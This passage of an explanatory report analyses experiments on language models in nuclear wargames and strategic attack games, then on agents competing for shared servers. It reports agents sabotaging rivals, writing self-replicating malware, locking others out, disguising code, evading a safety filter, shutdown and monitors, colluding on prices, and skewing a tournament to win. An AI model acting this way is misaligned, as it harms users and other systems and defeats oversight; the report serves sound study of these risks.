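At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent of games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. Full strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and twice GPT-5.2 chose a less severe action that an accident escalated to full nuclear war. No model ever chose a concession. The mildest action any model chose was returning to pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices.

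### What the scoring rewarded

The scoring rule makes these figures less surprising. If both sides fight a conventional war at 80, neither gains territory from the gap between their actions. If one jumps to 450, it gains territory, and if one offers a concession, it loses territory to any rival that does not concede at least as much. Payne describes each side's gain as the other's loss. The territorial score therefore left no bargaining range and no room for coercion in Schelling's sense.

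Nuclear retaliation also took little from the attacker's score, because the scoring deducted no points for dead civilians or ruined cities. Nuclear strikes did wear down both sides' forces (two sides fighting at 450 each lost about 23 per cent of their conventional strength per turn). In the attacker's calculation, D was the military strength and territory that retaliation would take away. Any weight a model gave to other losses had to come from its training or from the scenario's description of the stakes.

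Another rule directly rewarded crossing the nuclear threshold. Threats of strategic attack, numbered 850 and 950, counted as only 350 until one side had taken an action at 450 or above. Payne added this sensible penalty for bluffing to keep empty threats from winning territory, but it also meant that neither side could get full value from its largest threats until one of them had used a smaller nuclear weapon.

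Payne finds the absence of concessions puzzling and somewhat alarming, and suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to capitulate, or that they treat every concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that, under the game's rules, conceding lost territory and gained nothing. The models were shown the territory score, though not the hidden numbers, and Claude once mentioned that it led by 3.98 and was close to total victory. An experiment could test whether models are unwilling to concede only if conceding sometimes improved the outcome.

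### Did the threats deter?

Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions after which the rival's next move was visible, and the rival de-escalated after 25 per cent of them. For actions at 450 or above, the paper's text gives a rate of 18 per cent, but its table gives 4 cases out of 28, or 14 per cent. Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred and more often provoked escalation.

De-escalation is a demanding test of deterrence, though, because a rival that holds steady may have been deterred from escalating. Payne also counted 285 explicit conditional threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". The rival de-escalated in 27 per cent of cases, and the other 73 per cent include both rivals that escalated and rivals that held steady. The 25 and 27 per cent are better read as success rates for compellence, and Payne also thinks the models were using their nuclear weapons to compel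 rivals.

There is also no comparison with turns in which nobody made a threat. If rivals de-escalated after 10 per cent of ordinary conventional actions, a rate of 25 per cent after nuclear threats would suggest that the threats had some effect. If rivals de-escalated after 40 per cent of ordinary actions, the threats may have made de-escalation less likely.

The evidence about reputation is more informative. In the games without an early deadline, GPT-5.2 announced and took mild actions, and it lost all four games against the other two models. In one game it wrote, "I will not initiate a nuclear spiral when conventional responses remain available." In its private reasoning, Claude treated this restraint as a reason to press on. GPT-5.2 had the larger nuclear arsenal in these games, according to Payne, but its rivals put the chance of GPT-5.2 using it close to zero. When q is that low, a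 larger D adds almost nothing to deterrence.

Restraint did not always invite attack. When GPT-5.2 played against itself, the game lasted all 40 turns, neither side went beyond a nuclear warning, and the final gap was 0.48 points. When Claude played against itself, the game reached the nuclear level by the fourth turn and ended in seven. Rivals had rated both models as highly credible, so Payne argues that credibility can speed up a conflict as well as prevent one. The effect depends on what opponents expect an agent to do. Claude's opponents expected it to follow through on aggression, while GPT-5.2's expected it to hold back. Each pairing played only one game, so the contrast illustrates this idea but does not establish it.

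Claude's mild announcements also gave a rival little of the assurance that deterrence needs. At low levels of escalation, its actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time, but at levels from 200 to 500, it acted more aggressively than it had announced 70 per cent of the time.

Accidents weakened assurance further. They occurred in 18 of the 21 games, on 46 turns in all. No model told its rival that an escalation had been unintended, although the prompt suggested considering this. Rivals generally read the accidents as deliberate, and some models planned to exploit the confusion. An honest explanation might not have helped much, since a side that had escalated on purpose could have offered the same excuse.

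### Deadlines, rising rivals and the balance of power

The models' fortunes changed sharply when a game had an early deadline:

| Model | Wins with a 40-turn limit | Wins with a 12- to 20-turn deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

Most of this change came from GPT-5.2. Its average action rose from 78 to 200, while the averages for Claude and Gemini barely moved. In one game, whoever held more territory on turn 15 would win a mining concession outright. GPT-5.2 was behind on that turn, reasoned that it would have no later turn to recover, and won with a limited nuclear strike. Retaliation after the last turn could not change the result, so D was zero for scoring purposes. GPT-5.2's rivals had learned to expect restraint and were slow to recognize the threat. Gemini twice predicted that GPT-5.2 would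 stop short of a nuclear attack just before GPT-5.2 ended the game with one.

However, the deadline scenarios also had higher stakes than the others. In one, both sides were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated faced annihilation. Another included the statement that "all options must be considered" when the alternative was the destruction of the regime. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the rest of the scenarios. The models were also told about the 40-turn limit in the other games, so the comparison is between a near end and a distant one. The sample is also small. By Fisher's exact test, a shift as large as Claude's or GPT-5.2's would arise by chance about 6 per cent of the time, even if the games were independent of each other.

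Two scenarios described one state as rising and the other as declining. Payne reports that in every one of these games the models talked of acting before the balance shifted, which is the reasoning behind a preventive attack. But the prompt had supplied much of the idea. Claude, playing the rising state, remarked that, according to the scenario, the opportunity might not come again. In the rules as Payne describes them, forces change only through losses in combat, so the rising state never grew. Payne also gives no separate escalation rates for rising and declining states. Tingley's older experiment with students is the better test of preventive attack, because they faced a real shift in the odds from one round to the next.

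The effect of current strength is just as hard to isolate. In every game, Alpha had more warheads and was the designated aggressor, while Beta had the larger army and defended. Alpha won 10 of the 18 games between different models, but coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about 80% of the time. Swapping the models between the two states helps separate a model's habits from its position, but it doesn't separate the effect of Alpha's arsenal from the effect of its role as aggressor.

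### When the first attack ends the game

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) reports a much simpler experiment that changed its conditions one at a time. In each period, agents chose between attacking and doing nothing, and any attack ended the game at once. The prompt gave no numbers but ranked the outcomes from best to worst as attacking a peaceful rival, peace, both attacking, and being attacked while doing nothing. The prisoner's dilemma used earlier has the same order.

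In the baseline version, two agents played for an unknown number of periods. Each of the other versions altered one feature: it added a third agent, told the agents that there would be exactly ten periods, or let them send public messages. No game ran beyond ten periods in any version. Four models played each version 20 times, for a total of 320 games. Chupilkin counted any attack as a war, and the reported differences between versions imply the following rates for each model:

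| Model | Baseline | Three agents | Known last period | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All four | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

An attack ended the game, so the attacker could not suffer retaliation and could lose only the peace that might have followed. The experiment therefore tests the temptation to strike first and provides little evidence about threats of punishment. It also doesn't separate greed from fear, because the payoffs gave agents both a predatory and a pre-emptive reason to attack, and GPT-5 cited both in a single sentence.

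Claude Sonnet's complete restraint at baseline and GPT-5's near-constant aggression may partly reflect different readings of the rules. The prompt did not say whether payoffs added up from one period to the next. If they did, a long peace could be worth more than one successful attack. If the game counted only one payoff, attacking was better whatever the rival did. Sonnet wrote about giving up "an ongoing stream of second-best outcomes", while GPT-5 wrote that attacking guaranteed it would avoid the worst payoff. Rerunning the game with a prompt that says payoffs add up would show how much of the difference between the models remains.

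The clearest result is that every game ended in war when the agents knew which period would be the last, including all 20 of Sonnet's games. Nothing else differed from the baseline. Of the 80 wars, 60 began in the first period. The models' explanations often worked backwards from the tenth period, and Gemini's named this method, backward induction. The prompt closely resembles a textbook exercise, which may have encouraged the textbook answer. The same models might not reason this way in a task that does not look like game theory.

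Adding a third agent raises the war rate even if no agent becomes more aggressive, because one more agent might attack. Suppose that each copy of GPT-5 Mini independently stays peaceful half the time. Two copies would then avoid war in a quarter of games, which matches the baseline war rate of 75 per cent, and three would avoid it in an eighth, a war rate of 87.5 per cent. The actual rate with three copies was 95 per cent. The same calculation for all four models gives an average three-agent war rate of about 71 per cent, so the extra agent alone could explain roughly 6 of the 16 percentage points by which the war rate rose. Most of the rest comes from Sonnet, which went from no wars to six in 20 games.

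Letting the agents exchange messages reduced war, but nearly all the reduction came in the first period, before they could read any messages. First-period wars fell from 51 in the baseline to 33. Reassurance from the rival cannot explain that drop. An agent may have held back because it expected its own message to be useful later, or the mention of messages may have made the game look like one about cooperation. In the games that stayed peaceful, the agents used messages to build trust. One copy of GPT-5 proposed that each side announce any attack one period in advance. Such a promise was not binding, and a rational attacker would have had every reason to break it, since announcing an attack would invite the rival to strike first.

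Chupilkin also sorted the agents' private explanations by type. At baseline, 50.8 per cent were about cooperating over an unknown future and 27.9 per cent about precaution or striking first. Most games ended in war, but about five in six explanations came from games without one, because a peaceful game produced 20 explanations and a war in the first period produced only two. The percentages are therefore a poor measure of how common each motive was among the agents that attacked. Chupilkin warns that the explanations are generated text, not a direct view of how a model reached its choice.

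### Pressure from a stronger ally

Neither experiment left much room for a leverage attack. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) comes closer to testing one. It simulates the dispute over Greenland, in which the United States wants control of a territory of the Kingdom of Denmark, its much weaker ally. Six models at a time played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada for five rounds. In each round they chose from eight actions, including a cooperative offer, an appeal to an institution, economic pressure, a military threat and a concession.

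The accompanying theory models leverage as a simple game between the United States and Denmark. If the United States offers partnership and Denmark accepts, each gets 2. If the United States applies pressure and Denmark accepts, the United States gets 3 and Denmark gets 1. If Denmark resists pressure, both get 0. If it resists an offer of partnership, the United States gets −1 and Denmark gets 3. The United States does better by applying pressure whether or not Denmark resists, and Denmark does better by giving in to pressure than by resisting it. The theory therefore predicts that a stronger ally will use leverage successfully unless other allies step in.

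Eight models took part in the experiment, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.6. Adl and Williams varied the language of the prompt, its framing of the dispute and the instructions for Russia. They report 3,604 completed games, but when they checked the records of 3,615 archived games, they classified only 2,185 as real. They classified 1,160 as the output of a mock program that stood in for the models, and 270 as uncertain. None of the games in Danish or Chinese counted as real, so they base their main conclusions on the games in English. However, the number of actions in the English sample shows that it still includes 317 mock games and 70 uncertain ones, which together make up 15 per cent of the sample.

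With a neutral prompt, 10.7 per cent of actions in the English games were escalatory, meaning a military threat, economic pressure, aggressive public statements or withdrawal from an alliance. The rate rose to 28.6 per cent when the prompt presented an American acquisition of Greenland as a real possibility. When the prompt stressed international law and Greenland's right to decide its own future, the rate was 10.9 per cent. The mock games are unlikely to explain the whole rise. If these games were spread evenly across the prompts, they could account for at most 15 of the 18 percentage points, and that would require every action in them to be escalatory under the acquisition prompt and none under the neutral one.

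The low rate with a neutral prompt does not fit the prediction that the stronger side will always press. Adl and Williams suggest that the models already put some weight on fairness and reciprocity. They also tried to estimate those weights from the models' choices, using a condition under which fairness and reciprocity should outweigh material gain. All eight models met the condition, including Kimi, the most escalatory, so it did not separate cautious models from aggressive ones. Their own tests showed large errors in the size of the estimated weights.

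A more basic problem with using the escalation rate as evidence about leverage is that it combines all six roles, so a Danish military build-up in response to American threats counts the same as the threats. A higher rate could mean that the United States pressed harder, that its targets resisted more, or both. The experiment also kept American power the same and changed only the description of the crisis, so it cannot show whether a stronger state uses more leverage or whether a weaker target concedes more.

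Adl and Williams counted 58 games, or 1.9 per cent of those without technical failures, in which the United States obtained something substantial from Denmark or Greenland without coercion. They present this as proof that a peaceful route exists, and describe a five-step "playbook" that DeepSeek followed in 32 of the games, alternating offers with appeals to shared values and ending in an international institution. But 49 of the 58 games were in Danish or Chinese, so at least 23 of DeepSeek's 32 were in languages in which no game counted as real. The main results also lack a matching count of concessions that followed American pressure, which is needed to judge whether leverage worked.

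Instructing Russia to act as a spoiler lowered the escalation rate from 22.2 to 16.1 per cent, although Adl and Williams had expected it to rise. They suggest that a visible troublemaker may have led the others to coordinate on restraint. This is consistent with Chupilkin's result for three agents, because Russia was present in both versions and only its instructions changed.

### The same developers' models under different rules

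Models from the same developer rank differently on escalation across these experiments. Without an early deadline, GPT-5.2 was the most restrained of Payne's three models, while Claude Sonnet 4 won all six of its games by escalating. In Chupilkin's baseline game, GPT-5 almost always attacked and Claude Sonnet never did. Claude Opus 4.7 was the least escalatory model in the Greenland simulation. The experiments used different model versions, which may explain some of the reversal.

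The games' rules may explain more of the difference between the results. Holding back in Payne's nuclear crisis meant losing territory to any rival that did not, whereas holding back in Chupilkin's game kept open the chance of further peaceful periods. A model that tried to do well in both could therefore appear aggressive in the first and peaceful in the second. Payne also cites an earlier tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, covering nearly 32,000 decisions, in which OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative even when it hurt them. A betrayed player in that tournament could respond in the next round. Trusting too much is much more dangerous in Chupilkin's game because a betrayed player cannot respond.

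A statement such as "this model attacks in 95 per cent of games" describes the model's behaviour under a particular set of payoffs, time horizon and prompt. It may be a useful warning about systems that face similar conditions, but it is a poor guide to how the same model would behave if the victim could retaliate, a settlement would benefit both sides, or the operators punished unprovoked attacks.

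### An experiment that would separate motive from strength

None of these three experiments varies the reason for attacking independently of the rival's strength. A small extension of the cluster example could test the earlier prediction that retaliation deters leverage attacks more than removal attacks.

A language model would play agent A, and a fixed program would play B, so that B's responses stayed the same in every game. Forty processors would be at stake. In the removal version, A gains them if it disables B, and B can retaliate only if the attack fails. In the leverage version, only B can release the processors, so A has to damage B's work and wait for a concession, and B retaliates whether or not it concedes. Attacking uses up 5 processors' worth of work in both versions, and leaving B alone is worth 0. The experimenter would then change B's strength. With weak defences an attack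 succeeds with probability 0.9, and with strong defences with probability 0.1. The expected value of attacking is as follows:

| A's motive | Weak defences, retaliation does 20 in damage | Weak defences, retaliation does 100 in damage | Strong defences, retaliation does 20 in damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 29 | 21 | −19 |
| Leverage | 11 | −69 | −21 |

An agent that responds to these incentives should attack for either motive when B's defences and retaliation are both weak, and for neither when B's defences are strong. Stronger retaliation should stop the leverage attacks but not the removal attacks. If a model held back in all six cases, its restraint would come from its training or its reading of the prompt, not from deterrence. B's strength would also not be deterring a model that attacked in all six.

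The prompt would have to state the payoffs in full, including whether they add up over time, and avoid words such as "aggressor" or "survival" that push the model towards one answer. A should be able to offer to share the processors, with a real chance that B accepts, so that A can benefit from a peaceful choice. Further versions could add fear, by telling A that B will strike first with a known probability, or growth, by raising B's chance of winning from the next round. B should make an explicit threat in only half of the games, to supply the comparison missing from Payne's figures on deterrence.

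Such an experiment would need many more games than Payne's 21. It would take about 93 games in each of the two conditions to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between attack rates of 50 and 30 per cent at the usual significance level. Testing whether retaliation affects one motive more than the other would take several times as many. Chupilkin's 320 short games suggest that this is feasible if the rules stay simple.

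## How agents with incompatible tasks behave on shared computer systems

The experiments in the previous section told each model who its rivals were and which moves it could make. An agent working on a real computer system, by contrast, may discover another agent only when their work conflicts, and it can attack with any command its permissions allow. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes an experiment that gave agents this kind of freedom and was based on behaviour the company had seen in real use.

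### Three agents and one backend

In each run, Anthropic started three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer). A fourth machine held a Python backend, the part of an application that runs on a server. Each agent had to migrate the backend to another programming language, which meant rewriting it and putting the new version into service, but Anthropic gave each agent a different language. At first, no agent knew that the others existed. The backend could end up in only one language, so at most one agent could succeed.

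Runs lasted four hours, and each model had 120 of them. The models included Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the later Opus 4.8, and two from Anthropic's most capable line, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. Anthropic sorted the runs by how the conflict ended:

| Outcome | What happened | What became of the three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Force | One agent cut off the others' access to the server | One agent could finish and two could not |
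| Passivity | All but one agent refused to go on | One agent could finish and two gave up |
| Truce | All three agreed on a way to end the conflict | One agent finished by agreement, or all stood down |
| Not settled | The conflict outlasted the four hours | No version was secure |

Mythos 5 reached a truce in about 118 of its 120 runs (98 per cent). Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, and each model left dozens of conflicts unresolved. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

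With 120 runs, chance alone is very unlikely to explain so wide a gap. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Mythos 5's truce rate is about 94 to 99.5 per cent. But all 120 runs repeated the same situation, so the interval only describes how reliably Mythos 5 reaches a truce over this backend. Mythos 5 could do much worse in another dispute.

### From interference to escalation

The agents first interfered with each other without hostility. When one agent put its Rust version into service, it displaced whatever was running, and another agent then found its TypeScript version gone. Every model Anthropic tested quickly treated the interference as deliberate, although each rival was only following its own instructions. This mistake about intent differs from the attribution problem discussed earlier, in which a defender could not tell who had attacked it.

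Once an agent held that belief, it began to protect its own work and sabotage the others'. Agents disabled one another's accounts and disguised harmful code as a rival's. They also wrote programs that repeatedly stopped rival programs without further orders. Anthropic describes some of this code as self-replicating malware. Each defensive step also gave the other agents better grounds for the belief that had started the conflict, because another agent was now attacking them deliberately.

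Some agents then ended the fight by locking the others out. Mythos Preview, which had administrator rights, considered revoking the other agents' access and called the idea "Very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues." It weighed this against the prospect of an endless contest that would make the live system unusable. The reasoning resembles the earlier five-night example, in which two agents did better by fighting because peace would have required spending resources on defences every night.

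Others went passive and refused to escalate further. In the runs that ended in a truce, the agents worked out that their rivals had conflicting instructions and were not simply hostile. Many left apologies in the shared files, explained the conflict and asked for a person to step in. Opus 4.8 wrote in one run that its peers had acted with integrity and that it had "behaved badly". The agents also removed their harmful code, which mattered as much as the agreement, because an automated program keeps attacking after the agent that wrote it has agreed to stop.

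Anthropic suspects that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 escalated because they repeatedly failed to consider what the other agents were trying to do. This fits the transcripts, but the models also differ in training and general ability, so comparing them cannot isolate the cause. Telling every agent about the others' tasks at the start would be a better test. Sonnet 4.6's problem would be working out the situation if it then made peace as often as Mythos 5, and how it responds to a situation it understands if it kept fighting.

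The 98 per cent figure is also a poor measure of restraint, because it reflects only how each conflict ended. In some runs, a Mythos agent first won by force, then undid the lockout and agreed to a truce. Anthropic writes that Mythos-class models often locked the others out before resolving the conflict productively, and that models better at carrying out a plan can take forceful action more quickly. Counting every lockout, including those an agent later reversed, might put Mythos 5 much closer to the older models. On a live system, even a brief lockout could interrupt a repair or lose somebody's work.

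### Tournaments and who pays for a truce

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents settled the matter with a tournament that compared how well the application performed in each language, and the winner kept the backend. In the run Anthropic describes, the agent working in Rust, a language known for fast programs, proposed a measurable contest and noted privately that Rust would probably win. It called the proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled" and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the agents working in Go and TypeScript abandoned their users' instructions.

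The bargaining range shows how far an agent can skew a contest in its own favor before its rivals should fight instead. Suppose that putting its own version into service is worth 1 to each agent, that the three are equally strong, and that a fight reduces each agent's payoff by 0.1. Fighting is then worth 1/3 − 0.1, or about 0.23, to each. The Go and TypeScript agents should accept any contest that gives each of them at least a 0.23 chance of winning, which leaves the Rust agent up to 0.53. If a contest based on speed gives the Rust agent a 0.8 chance and the other two 0.1 each, those two should prefer to fight.

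The other two agents may have accepted because they misjudged the odds, or because they cared about more than their own migrations, such as leaving a working system behind. Their decision to concede after losing favours the second explanation. A tournament has the same commitment problem as the earlier lottery. Anthropic calls the tournament a commitment device, but describes nothing that would have stopped the losers from restarting the fight. An agent that valued only its own migration would have had no reason to concede while it could still win.

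The result was worse for the users, as a commentary on the experiment notes in its title, *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026). At least two of the three tasks had to fail whatever the agents did, so the truce didn't cause that loss. The users lost because the agents chose the winner themselves, using criteria that may not have matched the owner's. Suppose the application's owner values a Go version at 10, because the staff know Go, and a Rust version at 7. If Rust wins a speed contest, the owner loses 3, even if the agents run the contest honestly. A person could have settled the question in a minute, and the agents that asked for a human decision served their users better than those that held a tournament.

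Agents that cooperate can also harm people outside their group. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents sold the same goods, each instructed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching public listings. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a swarm of OpenAI agents that shared hacking methods on a message board and used them in an attack. The foundation knows of no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the swarm.

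### Removal, leverage or fear

A lockout is a removal attack, but it is milder than deletion because the rival still exists on its own machine. Stopping a rival's programs also removes it from the server, but only until the rival restarts them.

The agents probably also locked out their rivals because they expected more interference. An agent could take the server just by putting its own version into service, so it needed to cut off its rivals only if it expected them to interfere again. By that stage, the expectation was correct. A lockout can therefore be a removal attack with a pre-emptive motive. Much of the disguise was also defensive. In one run, Opus 4.6 planned to make its version look like a rival's so that the rival's automatic programs would leave it alone.

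An experimenter could test how much of the agents' use of force came from fear by replacing one agent with a program that installs its version once and then visibly stops. An agent that still locked this program out would not be responding to a likely attack. The models' written reasoning is weaker evidence, because an agent that wants the server and one that fears interference could both describe their rivals as a threat.

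None of the acts Anthropic describes is clearly a leverage attack, in which an agent stops a rival's programs and offers to leave them alone in return for a concession. The closest case is the series of runs in which a Mythos agent won by force and then restored access. An agent that holds the only working account may get its rivals to agree to terms they would otherwise have refused. But the Mythos agent might equally have restored access because it had come to see the lockout as wrong. If agents that first won by force also won most of the later tournaments, that would be evidence of leverage.

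Claw Times gives a clearer case of leverage, from a different test of an early version of Mythos Preview. The evaluation firm Andon Labs had the model run a business in a simulated market. The model turned a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer, then threatened to cut off its supplies to control its prices. This was leverage because the model needed the competitor to stay in business and charge the prices it was told to. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 were less aggressive in the same simulation, although they made peace less often in the dispute over the backend. In that dispute, the migrating agents supplied each other with nothing, so the only useful concession a rival could make was to leave.

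Anthropic has also seen an unplanned conflict between copies of Mythos 5, according to a passage from the safety document it published with the model, quoted in the Hacker News thread *System Card*. Several copies were solving mathematics problems, and a fault sometimes started them in the same directory, with shared files and a shared limit on requests. Many shut down the other agents there and used disguises and decoys to try to avoid being shut down themselves.

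The agents' tasks were compatible, since one agent's solution to a problem does not spoil another's, but sharing files and a request limit was enough to bring them into conflict. Some agents also wrongly blamed an automatic safety filter, which they thought was reacting to words in their reasoning, and changed their vocabulary to get past it. Fear explains the disguises well, but not necessarily the first shutdown, which may have been an attempt to free resources or to remove what looked like a stray duplicate. The incident involved the same model that settled 98 per cent of its disputes by truce in the later experiment.

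### Whether retaliation held anyone back

Nothing Anthropic quotes shows an agent dropping a planned lockout because a rival could do the same or worse in return, which is how deterrence by punishment would appear in its reasoning. The agents that stopped gave other reasons: the harm to colleagues, their own bad conduct, and the discovery that the other agents had legitimate instructions. When Mythos Preview did consider what its rivals would do next, it treated the prospect of an endless fight as a reason to lock them out.

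These few excerpts come from at least 600 runs, so they may omit agents that held back for fear of retaliation. Passive agents are the most likely to have done this. An agent might refuse to escalate because it expects to lose the exchange or because it thinks escalation is wrong, and its behaviour would look the same in either case.

Retaliation would have had little effect in this setting for two reasons. First, a successful lockout, like other removal attacks, leaves the victim unable to strike back. Second, an agent's work was already in danger before any lockout. If its version is worth 100 and rivals will replace it with probability 0.8 even if it stays peaceful, retaliation that raises the probability to 0.9 only increases its expected loss from 80 to 90.

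The agents also hid their automatic programs so that rivals could not disable them, which kept the programs from working as a deterrent. The programs were much like the retaliation script in the earlier cluster example, which had to be public to deter anyone.

In the runs decided by force, conflict ended because the losers could no longer act, while in most of the truces it ended because the agents changed their view of what the conflict was about. Such a truce does not depend on the balance of strength, so it might hold even after one agent gains an advantage, as the reversed lockouts suggest. However, it gives no protection against a rival that understands the situation and still wants the server.

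### Competing for memory, storage and quotas

Models from other companies have also been tested, though against simpler rivals. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes five scenarios of "malicious competition", each run in 20 versions in isolated test environments. The tests covered 13 models, for a total of 1,300 combinations of model and scenario version: five of Alibaba's Qwen models, two from DeepSeek, MiniMax-M2.5, GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

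In four of the scenarios, the tested agent shares something scarce with another program:

- Memory is running out, and the agent can shut the other program down.
- Both draw on a data service with a limited number of requests per minute, and the agent can use up the quota.
- Both extract records from the same database, and the agent can lock the other out with a maintenance command it has no authority to use.
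- The other program fills a small shared disk, and the agent can frame it for a safety violation so that a security system removes it.

In the fifth, the agent judges two other programs and can have the better one shut down because it prefers the one that runs on a language model. The agent is biased but does not compete for anything itself. Using up the quota is also a borderline case, since taking free resources before a rival does counts as an attack here only if the purpose is to deprive the rival of them.

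Huang and colleagues counted a failure only when the agent carried out the harmful act and got past a monitor, OpenAI's older GPT-4.1. An agent that shut down its rival but was caught did not count, so the true rate of attacks is at least as high as the failure rate. Qwen3.5-27B failed in 48 per cent of the competition cases and 32 per cent of cases across all four kinds of risk in the study. When the researchers warned the monitor about that model's strongest methods of evasion, the competition rate fell to 37 per cent. The agent's instructions had not changed, so the fall most likely reflects better detection rather than deterrence.

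These failures are hard to treat as spontaneous aggression, because a model with no general inclination to attack could behave the same way by obeying its prompt. In the published example of the memory scenario, the instructions listed direct shutdowns and fighting for resources among the ordinary ways to compete on the machine. They also required the agent to justify every action thoroughly. The agent had to load a 320-megabyte file with about 200 megabytes free, and the user had forbidden it to use a smaller sample. Gemini 3 Pro shut down the other programs.

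The researchers also labelled each scenario with a motive, such as self-preservation or power-seeking, but they did so when designing the scenarios, so the labels do not show why an agent acted. An agent that shuts down a program to free memory has made a removal attack whether or not it cares about its own survival. To predict failures, Huang and colleagues multiplied separate test scores for a model's motives, capabilities and skill at evading monitors. In the competition scenarios, the product had a correlation of 0.55 with the failure rates, so it accounts for about 30 per cent of their variation.

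These tests involve little deterrence. The rivals are mostly scripted background programs that cannot retaliate, bargain or respond to threats, and only the monitor could penalise the model. The scenarios therefore offer no chance of a truce, and they measure how readily a model removes a defenceless obstacle when its instructions favour doing so.

Agents competing for a shared system can make it nearly unusable even when none of them attacks another. Anthropic asked a group of agents to manage queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. Each agent tried to get its own jobs accepted by sending requests more often, up to 30 times a second. In one run, the agents sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. No agent was trying to harm another, so there was no attacker for a threat of retaliation to deter. Anthropic suggests a central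 forum where agents could agree on rules for using the system, but says the forum's success would depend on the models and their instructions.

### What carries over to deployed agents

Anthropic built the conflict into every run, so its results show what agents do when their tasks conflict, not how often that happens. The behaviour that inspired the experiment and the accident with the mathematics problems show that it does happen. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action, such as getting round access restrictions and submitting a sensitive form on a real website. None of the four involves agents attacking each other, but this is only weak evidence that such conflicts are rare, because the document gives examples and is not presented as a count.

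The agents in each run were also copies of one model, and copies tend to act alike. When Anthropic asked 30 agents to build a game together, 18 independently chose the same name for their code branch. Similar agents may find it easier to agree on terms, since a proposal that seems fair to one is likely to seem fair to the others. They can also make the same mistake together. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could communicate all settled on one strategy and then defected at the same moment.

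Agents from different developers would have less in common. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 failed comparatively rarely across their scenarios, while Gemini 3 Pro, which is similarly capable, failed more often. A Claude agent that stood down because it expected its rival to do the same might lose the server if the rival did not. The dispute over the backend also did not test what happens when one side lies about its instructions. In a separate test, Anthropic gave models four sources of information, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85 per cent of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent. Mythos 5 might therefore be harder to deceive in a truce, though spotting contradictions between four reports is easier than judging a single rival's promise.

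Newer models may behave differently again, since behavior can change a lot within a few versions, as it did between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, reviews a successor to Mythos 5 that Anthropic released after the experiment.

The set-up made conflict unusually likely, because the agents did not know about each other and at least some had permission to lock the others out. This goes against ordinary advice to developers. HubSpot, a business software company, tells programmers who run several coding agents at once to let each agent know what the others are working on and, for larger jobs, to give each its own copy of the files. Separate copies would probably have prevented the accident with the mathematics problems, but they would not have settled the dispute over the backend, because three finished versions would still have had to compete for one live server. In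 that case, an operator could prevent the simplest lockouts by denying agents the right to change each other's access, and could require a person to approve any version before it goes into service.
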